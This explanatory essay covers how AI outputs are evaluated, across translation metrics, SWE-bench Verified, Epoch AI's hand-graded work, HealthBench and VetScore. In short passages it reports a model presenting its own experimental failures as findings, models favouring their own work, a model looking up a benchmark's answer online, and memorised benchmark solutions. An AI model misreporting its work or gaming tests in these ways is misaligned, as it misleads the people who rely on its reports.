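The case for metrics without references is strongest when ranking translation systems. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement with people of any metric in 2025, and it needed only the source and the translation. Such a judge costs less than hiring translators and doesn't penalise a good paraphrase for differing from a reference. It may not need to be a large proprietary model, since Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can rank systems about as well as much larger ones.

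References still helped with single passages, where BLEU did better than GPT-4.1. The clearest evidence comes from TASER, a judge based on OpenAI's o3 that Lavie and colleagues tested with and without the reference. The reference raised its agreement on single passages from 0.499 to 0.549, but on systems only from 0.833 to 0.846.

WMT (2026) announced that any references for its latest metrics task would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed. This saves work and may avoid some human mistakes. But a corrected translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so BLEU would tend to favour that system and others with similar wording.

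Judges that need no reference may also become less reliable as more developers optimise for them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin et al., 2026) describes a system that generated a pool of translations for each passage and had language models compare them in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament. In tests on the 2025 texts, this method chose better translations than scoring each candidate separately. Another judge model that favours similar translations could then overrate the winners for the same reasons that COMET overrated systems tuned for it.

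### Reward models and metrics

Chatbot developers ran into the same problem largely on their own. A reward model, like a translation metric such as COMET, predicts people's ratings. Gehrmann argues that the two are nearly the same thing, but that the researchers who build them seldom read each other's work.

To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year from each field between 2021 and 2025 and used keywords to sort the papers they cited. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Samples of 100 and 200 papers gave similar results, though keywords are a crude way to sort papers.

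Translation researchers had used BLEU and similar metrics as training rewards by 2016, and soon found that models exploited them. They moved to metrics that compare meanings, which reduced the problem. RLHF came from work on games and robotics in 2017, and a 2020 study on summarisation popularised an algorithm for using it on text. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, cited none of the earlier research on training text generators with rewards and did not evaluate its reward model. Researchers later found that reward models gave higher scores to long answers and confident wording, much as metric researchers had found misleading correlations in their own tools.

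Gehrmann also gives an example of the problems this separation can cause. The paper on RewardBench-M, a test of reward models, reported that language models struggled to pick the better of two translations when human scores were close. It concluded that the task needed more sophisticated methods, without having tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran the 2022 version of CometKiwi, a translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on the same comparisons.

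| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 68% | 61% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% |

CometKiwi, the small metric, did better than GPT-4o on translations into German and Chinese, but much worse on translations into English. The result shows that the developers' conclusion was premature, because they had left out an obvious comparison. It doesn't make CometKiwi a good general judge, since the metric also did badly at ranking systems in WMT's 2025 test.

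Metric researchers also routinely separate the ability to rank whole systems, which a leaderboard needs, from the ability to score individual answers, which training usually depends on. Tests of reward models tend to combine the two. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems but did worse than BLEU on single passages, so the most accurate judge for a leaderboard could be a poor source of rewards for training.

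Even so, Gehrmann advises the two fields to share their methods without merging because, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lavie and colleagues similarly warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Switching to a different metric helps only if it makes different errors, but many translation metrics were trained on the same WMT ratings.

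Human evaluation doesn't share those particular errors, but in 2025 WMT still used the metrics to choose which systems people evaluated. Annotators evaluated about 18 or 19 of the roughly 40 entries in a typical language pair, so a good system that the metrics underrated could have been left out. For the next round, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every entry except obvious failures and judge translations by comparing them with one another.

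## Running tests on code and asking the maintainers

Code gets the strictest automatic checks of any model output because evaluators can run it, unlike a translation, and see whether it passes a test. The best-known evaluation of this kind is SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers of real software projects reviewed code that had passed the benchmark's tests, they rejected about half of it.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

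The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue (a public report of a bug or missing feature) that a developer has already fixed. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a set of changes to the code, called a patch.

A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should keep passing, so a model can't fix one feature by breaking another. The model never sees the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

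Suppose an app splits restaurant bills and rounds each share down to the penny. A user reports that three people sharing a £10.00 bill pay £3.33 each, which comes to £9.99. Two models each write a patch. Patch A always adds a penny to the first share, and patch B adds it only when the bill doesn't divide evenly.

| Test | Old code | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shares of £10.00 add up to £10.00 (must start passing) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
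| Three shares of £9.00 add up to £9.00 (must keep passing) | Passes | Fails, with £9.01 | Passes |

Patch A fixes the reported bill but overcharges the people sharing the £9.00 one, so it fails. Patch B also has a bug, but it counts as a solution because neither test covers that bug. Three shares of £6.66 come to £19.98, so a £20.00 bill would still be a penny short after patch B added its one penny.

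OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some of the original problems were vague or had tests that rejected good fixes. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers checked 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and 500 made it into the new version.

### What tests catch that readers miss

Someone who read patch A with the £10.00 bill in mind might well approve it, because the code is short and does what the user asked for. Running the second test exposes the mistake at once.

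An early study of ChatGPT found many mistakes that were just as easy to miss. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and found errors in 52% of its answers. Only 2% of the errors in its code were syntax errors, which a computer would flag immediately. Another 48% were logic errors, such as a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10, and so would never run. A further 39% involved library functions that ChatGPT had misused or invented.

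Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones without knowing which was which. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They could run the code and search most of the web, but they overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those answers contained errors. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their choices. In interviews, they also said that ChatGPT's polite, thorough, textbook-like style made it convincing.

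The 77% is less damning than it sounds. ChatGPT had given faulty answers to five of the eight questions in the study, so someone who picked its answers at random would have picked a faulty one about 63% of the time. With so few comparisons, the difference comes down to about three choices. But the programmers' preferences clearly didn't steer them towards ChatGPT's more accurate answers. (Programmers judging code under a time limit in the RLHF experiment also approved many wrong programs.)

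Tests would not have caught everything either. Only 28% of the faulty answers had errors in their code, while 54% had conceptual errors, which came from misinterpreting the question. One person asked why the file upload area of a web page wasn't working, and ChatGPT gave advice about file paths when the problem was the upload button. Tests can't be run on written advice like this. The free ChatGPT of 2023 used GPT-3.5, which was far weaker than today's models, so its error rate is now mainly of historical interest.

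### Patches that passed the tests but not the review

A patch that works may still be unfit for a real project. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, also want readable code that follows the project's conventions.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this on 18 issues from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge into the project.

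Eleven of the 15 patches had already failed the tests, so only the other four can show what tests miss. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these patches acceptable, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. So the model had saved some work, but less than passing the tests would suggest. METR calls the estimate very rough and notes that many software projects have lower standards than these two.

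Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, and METR's staff were not the maintainers. The next study, METR (2026), improved on both points. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them to overlook missing tests.

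The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's result by this baseline. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score would be 0.34/0.68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

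The adjustment treats the rejected human patches as a sign of how fussy or inconsistent the maintainers were. That seems reasonable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR also counted every patch above that 80% mark as a success. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

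The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the issue at all. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't work. GPT-5 wrote code of clearly lower quality than the Anthropic models.

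METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so better instructions or a second try might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to be widening by about 10 points a year, but this trend was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

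The gap may exist partly because developers increasingly train models with rewards from automatic tests. METR suggests that models may therefore improve most at what tests can measure, a problem translation researchers would recognize. These rewards do not penalize confusing function names or missing explanations.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

METR's maintainers found that tests were too lenient, and OpenAI found that many were also too strict. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the models' limits or flaws in the problems explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit.

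OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one problem, from a project called pylint, look for a function named "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses a different name will fail. In the restaurant app, a test would be too narrow if it required the first person to pay the extra penny when the user only asked for the shares to add up.

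In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, one SymPy patch fixed three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three, so models often fixed the issue they were given and still failed. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had struggled with, which are the most likely to be flawed. Still, 82 flawed problems out of 500 means that at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because a patch that fails a flawed test can also be wrong, and because METR did not select issues that models kept failing.

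The second problem was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, so their issues and fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for memorized answers. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini reproduced a fix with the correct line numbers when given only the problem's ID.

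OpenAI published a few striking examples but no overall count, so the audit doesn't show how many problems each model remembered or how much this raised its score. But memory can help with problems that have flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, needed a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

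Later scores make it harder to believe that the benchmark measures skill alone. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.5%, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a trade site. That leaves about 23 of the 500 problems unsolved. Even if all 23 were among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed, the model must have passed about 59 of the other flawed problems. It may be very good at guessing what a project's developers would do, but it may also have remembered their solutions.

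OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a competitive interest in dropping the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI included its own model among the examples of leaked answers, and Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Models can also look up an answer during the test. In its 2025 study, METR had to discard several runs in which Claude found the human developer's fix online. Epoch AI prevents this by cutting off network access and deleting the project history that comes after the issue.

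### Newer coding benchmarks

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, 15 points lower than on the older benchmark. It scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, another coding test.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests models on long tasks that they must carry out by typing commands. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%, according to MindStudio, a software company. Both leading models now have successors. It is still possible to tell models apart by their scores on these harder tests, which is hardly possible on a benchmark where scores exceed 95%.

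The choice of tests can also change which model ranks first. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

New problems reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answers, and better-written tests reject fewer good patches. But neither change rewards code that a maintainer can easily read.

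### A reader's preference and an expert's acceptance

Arena votes and maintainer reviews both count as "human evaluation", but they measure different things. An Arena voter picks the better of two answers, so an answer can win even if both are wrong. A maintainer judges each patch against the project's standards and can reject all of them. The maintainer may also have to keep the code working for years, while the voter doesn't have to deal with the answer again.

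In the restaurant example, a casual reader who had to choose between the patches might prefer A because it is simpler. A careful maintainer would reject both, A because it overcharges people and B because of the £20.00 bill.

Expertise is only part of the difference. The participants in Kabir and colleagues' study were programmers, but they had only a few minutes per question and would not use the answers. METR's maintainers knew the projects well and reviewed patches much as they would at work. Their decisions were also hypothetical, although METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly. None of these studies varied expertise, time and responsibility separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

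Maintainer acceptance is also an imperfect standard. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a model's result depends partly on who reviews it. Standards also vary with the purpose of the code. A script that someone will run once and delete doesn't need documentation. A maintainer who only reads a patch can miss a bug that a test would catch, which is a good reason to run the tests first and have maintainers review the patches that pass.

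Work other than code can also be judged by acceptance. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

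### Epoch AI's hand-graded work

Epoch AI has tried the same approach on its own jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to meet the same written criteria as an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

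Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say that if an employee had submitted any of these results, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who checked only whether the report was complete and well written could have missed that the low word budget had accidentally produced the central result.

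Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the average score down, so the score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

The next round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so Epoch has reason to keep grading by hand.

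Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when staff graded their work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. One likely explanation is that benchmarks mostly use tasks with clear goals that a program can grade, whereas Epoch's staff-graded tasks also require judgement about what matters and what to leave out. Hong and colleagues had already found in October that models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones.

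The 17-point gap is large, but it may be based on only a few tasks. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one and weighted them equally, each task would count for about 9% of the average, and a few poor results could account for most of the gap. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks, wrote the criteria and did the grading, so another employer could reasonably get a different gap or prefer the other model.

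## Scoring health answers with expert checklists

Epoch AI's staff could write the criteria for a few of their own tasks. Health questions are much more varied, and many have no single reference answer. Two doctors might give someone with back pain different advice and both be right, while a third answer could be dangerous. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades each answer with a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation.

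### How HealthBench works

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations with members of the public or health professionals, and 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. A language model generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make a model fail. Many have several turns, but the model being tested writes only the last reply.

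Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*: an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In their large sample of questions, about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

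A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a parent writes that an eight-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.6 °C. The model replies kindly, asks whether the baby is feeding normally, suggests offering milk more often and advises waiting until tomorrow to call a doctor. Waiting is dangerous because fever at that age can be a sign of a serious infection. A grader using an invented rubric might score the reply like this.

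| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help today | +10 | No | 0 |
| Asks about warning signs, such as poor feeding | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Suggests offering feeds regularly | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the fever passes | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply gets 2 of the 20 available points, or 10%. If it had told the parent to see a doctor today instead of waiting, it would have scored 100%. A worried parent might well prefer the original reply because it is reassuring.

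### How the judge model compares with physicians

To test the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on whether particular answers met particular criteria. It measured the judge's agreement with the physicians using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't do well by choosing "met" every time. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), the judge matched or beat the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

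Agreement among physicians is a fairly low standard, though. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. (They also cite a range of 55% to 75% for agreement, presumably on a stricter measure.) Because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.36.

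Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that a model can agree with physicians and still be wrong. They examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed on 66% of the cases, so GPT-4.1's accuracy could have been anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right about the rest.

GPT-4.1 also passed 246 (55%) of the 451 answers in which both physicians found a factual error. The physicians may have been wrong about some of these, but with so many disagreements, GPT-4.1 probably can't be relied on to catch the errors that ordinary voters miss.

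The comparison with physicians used only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations. It did not test the judge on the thousands of criteria written for single conversations. Some of those should be easier, since checking whether an answer mentions antibiotics and viruses takes little medical knowledge. But when *MeditronFO* (2026) graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, the new judge was more lenient on the conversation-specific criteria. gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher than in OpenAI's own report, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge.

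### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found that OpenAI could barely reduce the disagreement between physicians by replacing a few unusually strict ones or adjusting their verdicts. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 82% came from the particular case or from unexplained inconsistency. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about the ones in between.

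The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation left out something they needed to know or used ambiguous wording. Uncertainty in the medical evidence itself did not change the odds. A physician can recognise that an answer handles unsettled evidence well, but may have to guess what a vague question means. Clearer conversations would reduce disagreement only slightly, because missing information and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation.

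### Physicians' answers and models' answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working alone scored lowest, but they could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored physicians. Doctors may have scored lower partly because they don't normally write chatbot replies.

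The successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and covers clinicians' work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the benchmark, reports that 190 physicians helped produce 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. At least three physicians checked each task. For comparison, OpenAI had specialists write answers with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge.

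The table compares the specialists with GPT-5.4 and with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that uses the same model. The overall scores come from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*.

| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on diagnosis and treatment | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
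| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| Overall | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

The product's largest lead over physicians was in writing, where plain GPT-5.4 barely outscored them. This suggests the writing rubrics give points for a style of document that neither the physicians nor the plain model produced unprompted. The product's lead in diagnosis and treatment was smaller, and on difficult cases from ordinary clinical work it was statistically tied with the physicians.

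OpenAI had deliberately included more of the tasks on which its own models did poorly, which should have favoured the physicians. But OpenAI also wrote the benchmark, built the product and supplied the judge model, and such models are sometimes biased toward their own answers.

The highest HealthBench Professional score that Wizwand lists is 62.7, from May 2026, for a system called MDIA. Scores are hard to compare over time. In a 2025 OpenAI chart, GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, up from 0% for GPT-4o. But in June 2026, LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1. That figure is corrected for length, and the site doesn't record which judge OpenAI used, so the lower score is not good evidence that the newer model is worse at medicine.

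Physicians' overall opinions agree with the rubric scores. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs. Physicians can recognise many errors that an Arena visitor would miss.

### What a rubric adds to a preference

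The rubric records that the reply about the feverish baby failed to send the parent to a doctor and recommended waiting, which a vote against the reply wouldn't show. A developer can then count how often a model makes each mistake and check whether a new version makes it less often.

Other researchers can apply the same rubrics to a different product. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues searched Google for 3,611 HealthBench questions and graded the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, and scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to watch for, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it.

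The overviews scored low on completeness partly because they averaged 283 words and the rubrics describe what a good chatbot reply would contain. The harmful claims are harder to excuse. Checking the overviews' citations could not have replaced the rubrics, because an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it.

### Errors the physicians did not foresee

Suppose the reply about the baby had also recommended aspirin, which can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children. None of the four criteria mentions aspirin, so the score would still be 10%. Some HealthBench rubrics include a general criterion about factual errors that could catch this advice. But the judge would have to find the error on its own, and GPT-4.1 passed more than half of the answers that both physicians had rejected on this criterion.

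Vague criteria cause a similar problem. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer should not overstate certainty. Someone still has to judge how much certainty is too much.

### Whose opinion the points express

The number of points is also a judgement. If the physicians had deducted 2 points instead of 8 for advising the parent to wait, the same reply would have scored 40%. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for giving no rationale for its weights and no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence.

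*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. Each link includes the document's version and year, so a reader can see why an answer lost points and whether the advice is out of date.

However, guidelines can be wrong for a particular patient. Kaul and Khurshid estimate that about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional already rest directly on guidelines or similar documents. Large studies they cite found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of those departures are mistakes, but others are good decisions about unusual patients.

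Critics give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians that bases its answers on guidelines, recommended more furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians also failed to identify that one drug was causing the problem the other was treating. The critics chose this single case to make their point, but it shows how a rubric based on guidelines could reward the worse plan.

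The 2026 review *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* found that developers of reusable health benchmarks did not draw on users' experience when deciding how to score answers. A patient might give more weight than a physician to whether the advice is affordable or fits around a night shift.

### Longer answers

Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a model can raise its score by writing more. HealthBench Professional therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 5.9 points.

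The penalty seems about the right size for OpenAI's own models. OpenMFM reports that a setting for more detailed answers added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points before the penalty. The standard penalty for 1,300 characters is 3.8 points, so the extra text brought almost no net gain. But like style control, the penalty applies to useful detail as well as padding, and a patient with five medicines may need a longer answer than someone with a cold.

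### How VetScore weights claims by harm

HealthBench's physicians had to decide in advance which errors would be serious. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, instead rates seriousness after the model has answered. Like FActScore, it splits an answer into claims. A judge model then checks whether the passages quoted in the answer support each claim. Separately, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how much harm could result if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it.

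If claim $j$ has a harm rating of $w_j$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the quoted passages support it and 0 when they don't, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{\,2.426}\,(1 - v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,2.426}}$$

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight if all five ratings were equally common. The table uses four claims like those in their instructions to raters and treats them as one answer.

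| Claim | Harm rating | Weight | Score if only this claim is unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose of prednisolone given to cats | 5 | 49.6 | 0.29 |
| The share of animals that responded to a treatment | 3 | 14.4 | 0.80 |
| How omeprazole reduces stomach acid | 2 | 5.4 | 0.92 |
| What the abbreviation CKD stands for | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |

FActScore would give 0.75 in all four cases. VITAL's importance labels would not solve the problem either, because they depend on what the user asked, not on how much harm an error could do.

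A claim's harm rating can also depend on the claims around it. On its own, the highest dose a study tested is rated 1, since a vet wouldn't use it. If the answer adds that no animal had side effects at any dose, the rating rises to 4, because a vet could read the figure as a safe limit.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

To test VetScore, Kartáč and colleagues had 18 veterinary experts rate 4,068 claims, with three experts rating each claim. Six of the experts were experienced practitioners, and the other twelve were students or recent graduates. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.623 on whether the passages supported a claim but only 0.467 on how harmful the claim could be.

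The lower figure could mean that some raters were stricter than others or that they rated inconsistently. The researchers used a Rasch model to tell these apart. It estimates a harm level $\theta_n$ for each claim and a set of thresholds $\tau_{a,j}$ for each rater. The probability that rater $a$ gives claim $n$ a score of $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(k\,\theta_n - \sum_{j \le k} \tau_{a,j}\right)$$

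A rater becomes more likely to give a 4 than a 3 once the claim's harm level passes that rater's threshold for a 4. If a claim has a harm level of 1.0, a rater whose threshold is 0.5 will favour a 4 over a 3 by odds of about 1.6 to 1, and a rater whose threshold is 1.5 will favour a 3 by the same odds. The two raters can agree completely about how the claim compares with others and still score it differently.

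The raters differed mostly in their thresholds, so Kartáč and colleagues averaged these and calculated the score that a typical rater would give each claim. This removes the effect of a strict or lenient rater, but if all the raters underestimate a danger, the adjusted score will too.

### How well VetScore worked

Splitting the task into small decisions clearly helped the best judge model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with scores based on the experts' ratings, compared with about 0.45 when it gave a single overall score that took harm into account.

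The harm weights did not improve the main score, whose correlation was slightly higher without them (0.81). That score measures the share of potential harm that lacks support, which depends mostly on which claims are supported. The weights did improve the correlation when Kartáč and colleagues measured the total amount of unsupported harm (0.75 with them, 0.68 without). They also helped flag passages with a dangerous unsupported claim. The strongest judges found at least 80% of these passages using the weights, and fewer than half of the passages flagged without the weights were dangerous.

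Claim splitting was a smaller source of error. The researchers inspected 120 segments, most of them about a sentence long, and found flaws in 11 (9%). In five, the wording of a claim had changed the original meaning. Three had not been fully split, two left a reference such as "it" unexplained, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the flaws changed those segments' scores by an average of 0.07.

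VetScore checks claims only against the passages that the answer quotes, so a false claim from a bad source would pass. No one has yet validated it for human medicine. PrimVeterinary, which runs a question-answering service for vets, employs two of the researchers and paid for the expert ratings.

VetScore also can't detect omissions, which would be a serious gap in human medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark based on real consultations, found that omissions accounted for most of the potential harm from models' advice. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports the benchmark's results for 100 cases, in which the rate of potentially severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. HealthBench can penalise omissions because its physicians list what a good answer should include, but they have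 to write a separate list for every conversation.

### From scores to patients

In the 1990s, medical researchers began to worry that drug trials were measuring blood test results instead of whether patients lived longer. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI now has the same problem. They examined 789 studies in which language models planned or recommended treatment, and in about 89% of them the standard for a good answer had no connection to what happened to patients.

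OpenAI reports that among the health responses ChatGPT gave real users, the share with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months in 2026. An automatic monitor flagged the problems, and OpenAI doesn't report how many errors the monitor misses or what users did with the advice.

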